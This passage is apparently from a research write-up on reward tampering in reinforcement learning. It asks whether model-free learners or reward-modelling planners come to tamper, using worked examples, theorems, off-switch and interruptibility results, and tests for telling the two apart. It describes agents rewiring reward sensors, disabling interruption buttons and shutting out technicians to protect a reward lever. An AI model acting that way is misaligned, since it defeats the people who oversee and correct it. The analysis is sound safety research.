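A policy-gradient learner has no minimum rate of exploration to keep it trying the lever after early losses. With the update rule used earlier, a learning rate of 0.1 and an average reward near 1, three early losses reduce the odds of pulling the lever to about 30% of what they were, so the next try takes more than three times as long to come.

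The hot stove effect therefore gives some protection against tampering that fails often and lowers reward when it fails. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad. A designer who lowers the learning rate to make training more stable may thus weaken this protection.

The effect can also push a learner towards tampering, because it favours whichever action gives steadier results. Tampering that works every time may be steadier than a difficult task. If the rewards in the example are swapped, so that the job gives 20 one time in ten and −1 otherwise while tampering reliably gives 1, the same calculation shows that the agent would prefer to tamper about 95% of the time, even though the job brings more observed reward on average. Metoyer's reset button was reliable in this way, while reaching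 the goal depended on a long run of correct moves.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A learner can recover from an unlucky loss unless the loss destroys it. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 5 per pull, but each pull has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the agent permanently, ending all further reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, always doing the intended task for a reward of 1 per step is worth 1,000, while always pulling the lever is worth about 450. A model-free learner cannot find this out in time. Every pull it survives gives 5, so the lever looks five times as good as the intended task until the pull that destroys the learner.

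Training usually avoids the problem by resetting the environment after each episode. Destruction then only ends the episode early with a low return, and the agent can learn to avoid it in later episodes. Resetting doesn't help if the damage outlasts the episode, as when a program deleted the stored answers that GenProg's later tests depended on, or if the agent learns while it is in use.

Exploration makes such accidents likely. If one of four actions is fatal in a state that the agent keeps revisiting, an epsilon-greedy agent with $\epsilon = 0.1$ has at least a 1 in 40 chance of taking it on each visit. Its chance of surviving 100 visits is at most 8%. A better exploration method would have to avoid the fatal action and still find the best behaviour.

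Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that it can't, if "the best behaviour" means the best in any possible world. They consider an agent that acts forever without restarts and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

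$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^\pi$ is the agent's expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same position. An agent stuck in a trap can satisfy this condition, since nothing it could do there would help.

The theorem concerns events that are "accessible infinitely often". An event is accessible in this sense if a recognisable situation keeps recurring from which following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some probability $\delta$ above zero. If no course of action in the agent's actual world leads to near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1, any given event either happens at some point or stops being accessible infinitely often. If the event is the agent's own destruction,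 the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that is unable to destroy itself "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing many others.

The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose it carried out some plan only 10 times, although the opportunity kept recurring. A second world could be identical to the first until someone carries out the plan an eleventh time, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The agent never makes the eleventh attempt, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way. In the second world it keeps passing up a future worth 1 for one worth less, so it is not optimal there, contrary to assumption. The agent must therefore repeat every plan without end. If one of these plans is fatal with probability $\delta$,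 the chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\delta)^n$, which shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows. For $\delta = 0.01$, it is about 37% after 100 attempts and less than 1 in 20,000 after 1,000.

The theorem rules out a method of exploration that is safe everywhere and still sure to find the best behaviour. Being sure to find the best behaviour is a demanding standard, and ordinary model-free learners don't meet it. The three agents that Cohen and colleagues describe as meeting it, or a slightly weaker version, are all Bayesian and keep a set of models of the world. An epsilon-greedy learner with $\epsilon = 1/t$ falls short because it can miss events that appear only at ever longer intervals. The theorem therefore doesn't predict what will happen to Q-learning in a gridworld.

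An agent with a more modest aim can explore more safely. A Bayesian agent that weighs its prospects may eventually decide that further experiments aren't worth the risk, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. They also designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They tested it in a simulated grid with reward dispensers and permanent traps, where the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and outperformed both its mentor and the three agents that explored for themselves. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps.

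A mentor who never tampers would likewise keep Mentee from tampering while it explores. Mentee might still tamper when it acts on its own beliefs, just as Cohen and colleagues warn that it could walk into a trap by generalising badly.

### A tamper that can be tried only once

The theorem also applies to successful tampering, since that is an event. An agent that explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal will eventually tamper at least once, unless the opportunity stops recurring. Because of the assumption about near-maximal reward, the theorem doesn't cover a tamper that fixes the reward at its maximum forever, but the definition of optimality is enough for that case. As long as the agent can still achieve that tamper with certainty, the best possible value is 1, and the agent's own value must approach 1.

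An agent learning by trial and error may be destroyed before it ever tampers successfully. If each new thing it tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering successfully and a 1 in 100 chance of destroying it, the agent will tamper before it is destroyed only about 9% of the time.

The theorem gives no such assurance about a tamper that the agent can try only once, perhaps because a door to the reward equipment opens only once or because the designers lock it after a failed attempt. Since the opportunity doesn't recur, the theorem holds whether or not the agent takes it, and even an agent that explores forever may miss it. At the odds calculated earlier, an epsilon-greedy agent has a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding on its one opportunity if the tamper takes one step, and a 1 in 102 million chance if it takes five.

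Such an accident could still have lasting effects, for example if it permanently changed the reward function. But it would not be learned behaviour, because the agent had not been rewarded for tampering before and will have no chance to repeat it. If the environment restarts and the door opens once in every episode, the agent has a new chance each time, and reward can reinforce tampering like any other behaviour.

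## Whether trial and error can replace a model of the reward process

A learner that relies on trial and error needs many opportunities to tamper with its reward, whereas a planner with a good model of the reward process could exploit an opportunity that arises only once. If the opportunity recurs many times and none of the learner's experiments are fatal, the learner may end up doing exactly what the planner would do. A theorem about Q-learning supports this, though it assumes a lot about the environment.

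### Where Q-learning and a planner agree

Suppose the agent's world has a finite number of states, including those in which its reward equipment has been altered. The highest return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, written $Q^*(s,a)$, satisfies the equation

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\hat R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

where $\hat R$ is the observed reward and the average is over everything that could follow. A perfect planner knows all the probabilities and solves the equation by calculation, as value iteration does. Q-learning sees one reward and one next state at a time, but each update moves an entry towards a sample of the right-hand side.

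To see why this works, suppose the worst entry in the table is wrong by $e$, and the agent uses this faulty table to calculate the right-hand side for every entry and replace the old values. The rewards are correct, so the only error comes from the second term, which is wrong by at most $\gamma e$. Each full round therefore multiplies the worst error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds are enough to cut the error to 1% of its original size, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 rounds are enough.

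Because samples are noisy, the learning rate for each entry also has to shrink at a suitable speed. If $\eta_n$ is the rate at an entry's $n$th update, the requirements are

$$\sum_n \eta_n = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_n \eta_n^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets an entry move any distance from its starting value, and the second makes the noise die away. A rate of $1/n$ meets both. The table then converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the discount factor is below 1, and every state-action pair is visited infinitely often.

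The observed reward can differ from the intended reward. If the policy that earns the most observed reward is to open a cabinet, rewire a sensor and permanently stop doing the task, the values in the table will eventually lead the agent to that policy, which a planner would also choose. In such a world, trial and error can completely replace a model of the reward process.

### What the proof needs from the world

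An agent can easily keep revisiting every entry on a grid of 25 squares, where four actions per square make only 100 entries. Suppose instead that the reward equipment is a panel of 30 switches, each action flips one switch, and one setting of the panel fixes the reward at its maximum. The panel has $2^{30}$ settings with 30 possible flips in each, or about 32 billion entries. At a thousand flips per second, trying each entry once would take about a year. Finding the right setting by chance would take less time, roughly a billion random flips, or 12 days. An agent that had learned the right setting from the wiring diagram would need at most 30 flips.

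Convergence also requires that the learner can return to every state, so no mistake can be permanent unless the environment restarts. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the convergence argument mainly for this reason. If taking drugs on the other side of the world brought a huge reward, value iteration would eventually carry that value back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get them. Turner argues that real agents don't explore like that, because one that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself, so they need not try tampering either.

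This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a guarantee. But a learner doesn't have to try everything to tamper. In the earlier example with two actions, three accidents were enough, even if the agent explored nothing else. Whether a learner finds a particular way of tampering depends on how likely it is to do so by accident, which the theorem doesn't address.

The environment must also stay fixed, which is doubtful if people respond to what the agent does. Suppose an auditor checks the agent's steps at the same rate as the agent has recently tampered. Tampering gives a reward of 5 if the auditor doesn't check and 0 otherwise, and honest work gives a reward of 1. If the agent tampers on a share $q$ of its steps, each act of tampering gives an average reward of $5(1-q)$.

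An agent that always takes its best-rated action has nowhere to settle. When it tampers all the time, tampering is worth nothing, and when it stops, tampering is soon worth 5 again. A policy-gradient learner can settle at $q = 0.8$, where both actions pay 1 and the average update is zero. Its average reward is then 1, no more than it would have earned by never tampering. A planner that could predict the auditor would choose $q$ to maximise

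$$5q(1-q) + (1-q) = 1 + 4q - 5q^2$$

This peaks at $q = 0.4$ with an average reward of 1.8. The planner earns nearly twice as much because it takes into account that each tamper makes later ones less rewarding. A Q-learner could learn this too if the state it observes included the auditor's current rate of checking and its discount factor were high enough, since the world would then be fixed again and the theorem would apply. The proof also fails for reward equipment if the learner can't tell from its observations whether someone has altered it, because the same state then yields different rewards at different times.

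The proof covers tabular learning. Neural networks have no general guarantee of this kind, although they can generalise to states they have never visited.

### Hypotheses about where reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent will tamper because it works out where its reward comes from. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen states the argument's first assumption, that an agent above a certain level of competence has to be able to "hypothesize well about the origin of the reward". He expects it to do so at least as well as people do.

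Cohen and Hutter describe a thought experiment in The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. So far, the agent's reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which number determines its reward, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so from then on it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

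Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how plausible the agent finds the camera hypothesis and on how much time it has left. Suppose the box shows 0.5, and preparing a sheet marked 1 takes one step without reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.5 on each of the remaining $H$ steps. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of $p$, the test pays when

$$0.5\,pH > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad pH > 1$$

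If the probability is 1 in 100, the agent should run the test when it has more than 100 steps left. If the probability is 1 in a billion and five steps are left, it shouldn't.

Cohen accepts that the argument doesn't apply to some learners. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says that a policy for a narrow task could probably do well without reasoning about what it is supposed to achieve. A chess program is unlikely to test whether its reward comes from winning or from a computer that registers wins, because the second hypothesis is much more complicated. A very myopic learner wouldn't run the test either, because it would take up too much of the period over which the learner tries to maximize reward.

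He doesn't think trial and error can replace hypotheses in general. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to work out what earns points. A designer might find such a policy by randomly altering programs and keeping the best, but the winning program would itself have to reason about its goal as it played.

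This seems right for a task that changes every 50 plays. It is less convincing for a task that stays the same, because a learner then has time to find out which actions are rewarded without modelling why. In the room with the camera, a model-free learner might hold up a sheet of paper by accident, receive more reward and do it again. Its behaviour in that situation would soon look like that of Cohen's agent. But the accident raises only the value the learner assigns to one action in one situation. Cohen's agent has learned a fact that also applies to every other way of changing what the camera sees, including photographs, screens and a second camera.

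The later steps of the argument depend even more on a model of the reward process. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to put all available energy into protecting its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. An asteroid could destroy the camera only once, so an agent could not learn to defend against it by trial and error.

Cohen doubts that the argument extends to agents that are only somewhat advanced. He says people would shut down an agent that did anything visibly bad, so tampering would be a poor way to earn reward over the long term. But the threat of shutdown can deter only an agent that foresees it. A learner without a model has no reason to hide its tampering until somebody has punished it for tampering in the open. The agent in REALab that moved its reward blocks in 78% of episodes was far from advanced. Tampering learned by trial and error should therefore appear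 at lower levels of ability than Cohen's argument covers, and be easier to notice.

### What people can see and random search cannot

Everitt and colleagues (2021) make a weaker claim about a wider range of agents. They argue that because people can see how various ways of tampering would bring an agent more reward, there is "no principled reason" why a future learning system couldn't find them too. This is hard to fault as an argument that tampering is possible. But people found these exploits by understanding them, so the argument doesn't support the idea that an agent could find them by trial and error alone.

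In one of the paper's examples, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. If the sequence needed only 50 exact moves, with four choices at each, random play would succeed about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. In another, hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Almost any random string of data would fail as an update, and near misses would earn no reward that could guide the search.

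The paper's analysis of incentives applies whether the agent plans with a model of the reward process or learns by trial and error. It uses causal diagrams, in which tampering can be a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action through the reward process to its reward. If a designer removes every such chain, a planner has no reason to tamper, and a model-free learner won't learn to, because accidental tampering brings it no extra reward. As the paper notes, however, the presence of a chain doesn't prove that an agent will tamper.

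### Behaviour that has never occurred

Turner thinks reward shapes an agent's habits and aims but doesn't automatically become one of those aims, and that most discussions of tampering misunderstand this. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish, moving towards it and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it could press the button itself, but that would mainly make it press the button more often, and its training has given it no reason to want that.

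Turner's essay is about "reward optimizers", agents that reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward at all. Turner expects deep reinforcement learning to produce few agents that are mainly reward optimizers, and a later note limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

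For a learner with a table, part of the argument is true almost by definition, since the entry for an untried action never changes. Turner also considers what would happen if the agent pressed the button by accident early in training. Turner's answer is to "keep the button away from the AI until it can model the effects", which doesn't dispute that early presses would lead to more presses. In the tomato world, nothing kept the agent away from the bucket, which plays the role of the button, and A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to stay under it. At least in that one environment, A2C behaved as Turner's definition of a reward optimizer describes.

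Turner's advice also implies that a model can prevent tampering. If an agent aims to clear up rubbish and foresees that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that only presses buttons, it has a reason not to press it. A learner without a model can't foresee this, so it lacks that reason. Whether a model makes tampering more or less likely therefore depends on what the agent already aims for, and Turner and Cohen disagree about that.

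In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that training is likely to favour policies that aim for reward. An agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually earn more by picking the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. Limited exploration would hide this difference only if reward and success at the task always coincided. For example, if a rater makes mistakes on 5% of tasks, an agent that predicts the mistakes can earn more on those tasks than one that does the work properly. Cohen makes a similar point in the Hear This Idea interview when he asks whether an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to earn it.

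Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, replies that an agent may come to care about the task from its first few rewards and then deliberately avoid experiences that would change its aims. The disagreement is hard to settle by argument because it depends on which aims training produces first. Both sides assume an agent that understands its situation, so their arguments have little bearing on a simple learner in a gridworld.

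A trained policy can include tampering that the agent has never tried, either because a neural network generalises or because the designer trains it on simulated experience, as in Dyna. Cohen points out that evolution could not adapt anyone to sperm banks before they existed, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that have not yet arisen. If the model includes the reward equipment, the policy can learn tampering from this training, even if it does no planning when it acts.

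### Telling the two routes apart

A high rate of tampering during training doesn't show how the agent came to tamper, but an experimenter can find out more by changing the equipment afterwards. Suppose an agent has learned to pull a lever that raises its reward. The table gives its expected behaviour after four such changes.

| Change | Agent that relies on trial and error | Agent with a model of the reward process |
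|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the lever | Returns to the old place | Goes to the new place |
| The agent sees someone disconnect the lever | Keeps pulling for a while | Stops at once |
| A new device offers a single chance | Succeeds about as often as chance allows | Often succeeds |
| Someone comes to remove the lever for the first time | Carries on as before | Tries to prevent it |

These predictions are for clear cases, and each test has pitfalls. For example, a neural network that recognises levers by sight may go to the new place only because the lever there looks familiar. To rule this out, the experimenter could offer a familiar-looking lever with no connection to the reward and an unfamiliar switch with a visible cable running to the reward equipment. The agent should choose the switch if it understands the equipment and the lever if it is generalising from appearance.

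With the disconnected lever, the update rule determines the length of the delay. If the lever's entry in the Q-table has reached 5, the job's entry is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each unrewarded pull multiplies the lever's entry by 0.9, so it falls below the job's entry after 16 pulls. An agent with a model needs no unrewarded pulls, provided that it understood what it saw.

The agent should see the disconnection somewhere other than at the lever. A loose cable beside the lever would make the scene a new state for a tabular learner, with all its entries at 0, and the learner might stop pulling only because it had no experience of that state. Psychologists take a similar precaution when they teach a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant in a separate setting, and then check whether the rat still presses.

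Experience replay can also make an agent without a model look like a planner. Suppose the agent has often walked down a corridor to the lever, and the experimenter now places it directly in the lever room, where it learns that the lever no longer gives reward. Without replay, the entry for walking down the corridor stays high until the agent walks there again. With replay, the learner can retrain on its stored walks using the lower value of the lever room, so the agent may avoid the corridor at once, as a planner would. Freezing the learner's updates before the test rules out replay as the explanation.

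The test that allows a single attempt is the most demanding and the easiest to interpret. If the new device needs an exact sequence of five moves with four choices at each, an agent acting at random succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. If 20 frozen agents get one attempt each, the probability that at least one succeeds by chance is about 2%, and the probability that two or more do is about 0.02%. The device has to be unlike anything from training, because otherwise an agent that succeeds may just be repeating an old routine.

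### Whether a learner protects its source of reward

The threat in the last row of the table is new to the agent. If a threat recurs throughout training, a model-free learner may learn to guard against it. The off-switch environment, from Leike and colleagues' 2017 set of gridworlds, is a test of this kind. The agent gets a reward of 50 for walking down a narrow corridor to a goal, and loses 1 on every step. One square in the corridor stops it half the time and holds it there until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the room disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the route longer. The designers want an agent that ignores the button and neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

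Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 4. Leaving out discounting, the expected returns are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(50-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) = -30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50 - 14 = 36$$

Pressing the button gains far more reward than the detour loses, and in this example it would still be worthwhile if the detour added 69 steps. A learner that sometimes steps on the button by accident can discover this without representing what an interruption is. Leike and colleagues report that A2C and Rainbow generally learned to earn high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden score in environments where the two differ. The off-switch environment is one of these, so the learners probably used the button.

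The result can depend on how the designers interrupt the agent. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) studied interruptions that override the agent's action instead of holding the agent in place. According to Leike and colleagues' summary of their findings, Q-learning is safely interruptible in this case, while SARSA and policy-gradient methods are not, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

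These results follow from the update rules. Suppose the interruption replaces "move on" with "wait", and the learner records "wait" as the action it took. The Q-table's entry for moving on then changes only when the agent actually moves on. Since Q-learning values the interruption square by its best-rated action, it treats the square as though the agent could always leave. It therefore values the direct route at 40 and the detour at 36, so the agent ignores the button. A policy-gradient learner uses the whole return, including all the waiting, which is $-30$ for the direct route and 36 for the detour, so it learns to press the button. SARSA also counts the waiting.

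If the learner instead records that it chose to move on and stayed where it was, it treats the interruption like a faulty floor that kept it from moving. Q-learning then includes the delay in its estimate, which gives the learner a reason to press the button. Whether the learner resists interruption can therefore depend on how the program records an interrupted move.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt studied the wider problem of what various algorithms eventually learn when something changes the agent's actions between choice and execution. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, ignore the changes completely. Others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lower their reward. These include evolutionary search, which compares whole policies by the reward they earn. Keeping the best of many Q-learners, as in population-based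 training, could therefore favour those that happened to press the button.

Q-learning's indifference doesn't extend to threats against a source of reward, because removing a lever changes the world and not the agent's action. Suppose the lever pays 5 per step, and on each step there is a 10% chance that a technician removes it, after which only the job is left, at 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the unguarded lever is worth about 31. If the agent first spends one unrewarded step shutting the door, and the technician can't get in, the lever is worth

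$$0.9 \times \frac{5}{1-0.9} = 45$$

Q-learning will therefore learn to shut the door if it tries both shutting it and leaving it open over enough episodes. With a discount factor of 0, it would never learn to do so. A model-free learner can learn to protect its tampering from a routine threat, but only after losing the lever repeatedly, whereas a planner could shut the door before the technician's first visit.

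### Models inside model-free learners

All these comparisons assume that a model-free learner has no model. That assumption is safe for a tabular learner, but a neural network trained by a model-free algorithm may develop a model because predicting the effects of its actions helps it earn reward.

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines an agent trained on this game with a model-free algorithm. The agent's network has a memory and does several rounds of computation before each move, but its designers gave it no model of the game and no procedure for searching through moves.

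Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read information from the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe tried to predict whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another did the same for pushing boxes. The probes recovered routes that the agent had not yet taken, and these routes improved as the network did more rounds of computation. The process resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

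A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also changed its activity directly. By inserting the pattern for a different route, they could steer the agent onto that route. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the internal plans affect behaviour.

The finding means that researchers can't tell from an algorithm's name whether an agent plans. R2D2's tampering in REALab would have looked the same if its network had learned to predict the effects of pushing a block. To find out whether it had, a researcher would have to probe the network or run tests like those with the lever.

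Even so, the Sokoban agent models boxes and walls, which doesn't imply that it also models how its reward reaches it. Doing so wouldn't earn it any more reward in the game. Sokoban also differs from most tampering experiments because its puzzles vary. An agent that faces a new layout each time can't rely on a memorised route, so it benefits from a general method of finding one. If the reward equipment stays in the same place and works the same way throughout training, an agent can earn just as much reward with a fixed habit as with a general method.

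A learner is more likely to develop a model of its reward process if that process keeps changing in ways that affect how the learner should act. Cohen's series of video games would change it this way, since each game awards points for something different. Training on such a series with REINFORCE or PPO, with no model in the algorithm, could still produce a network that tests hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Trial and error would then have built a model of the reward process instead of replacing it, and the trained agent could tamper in ways it had never tried.
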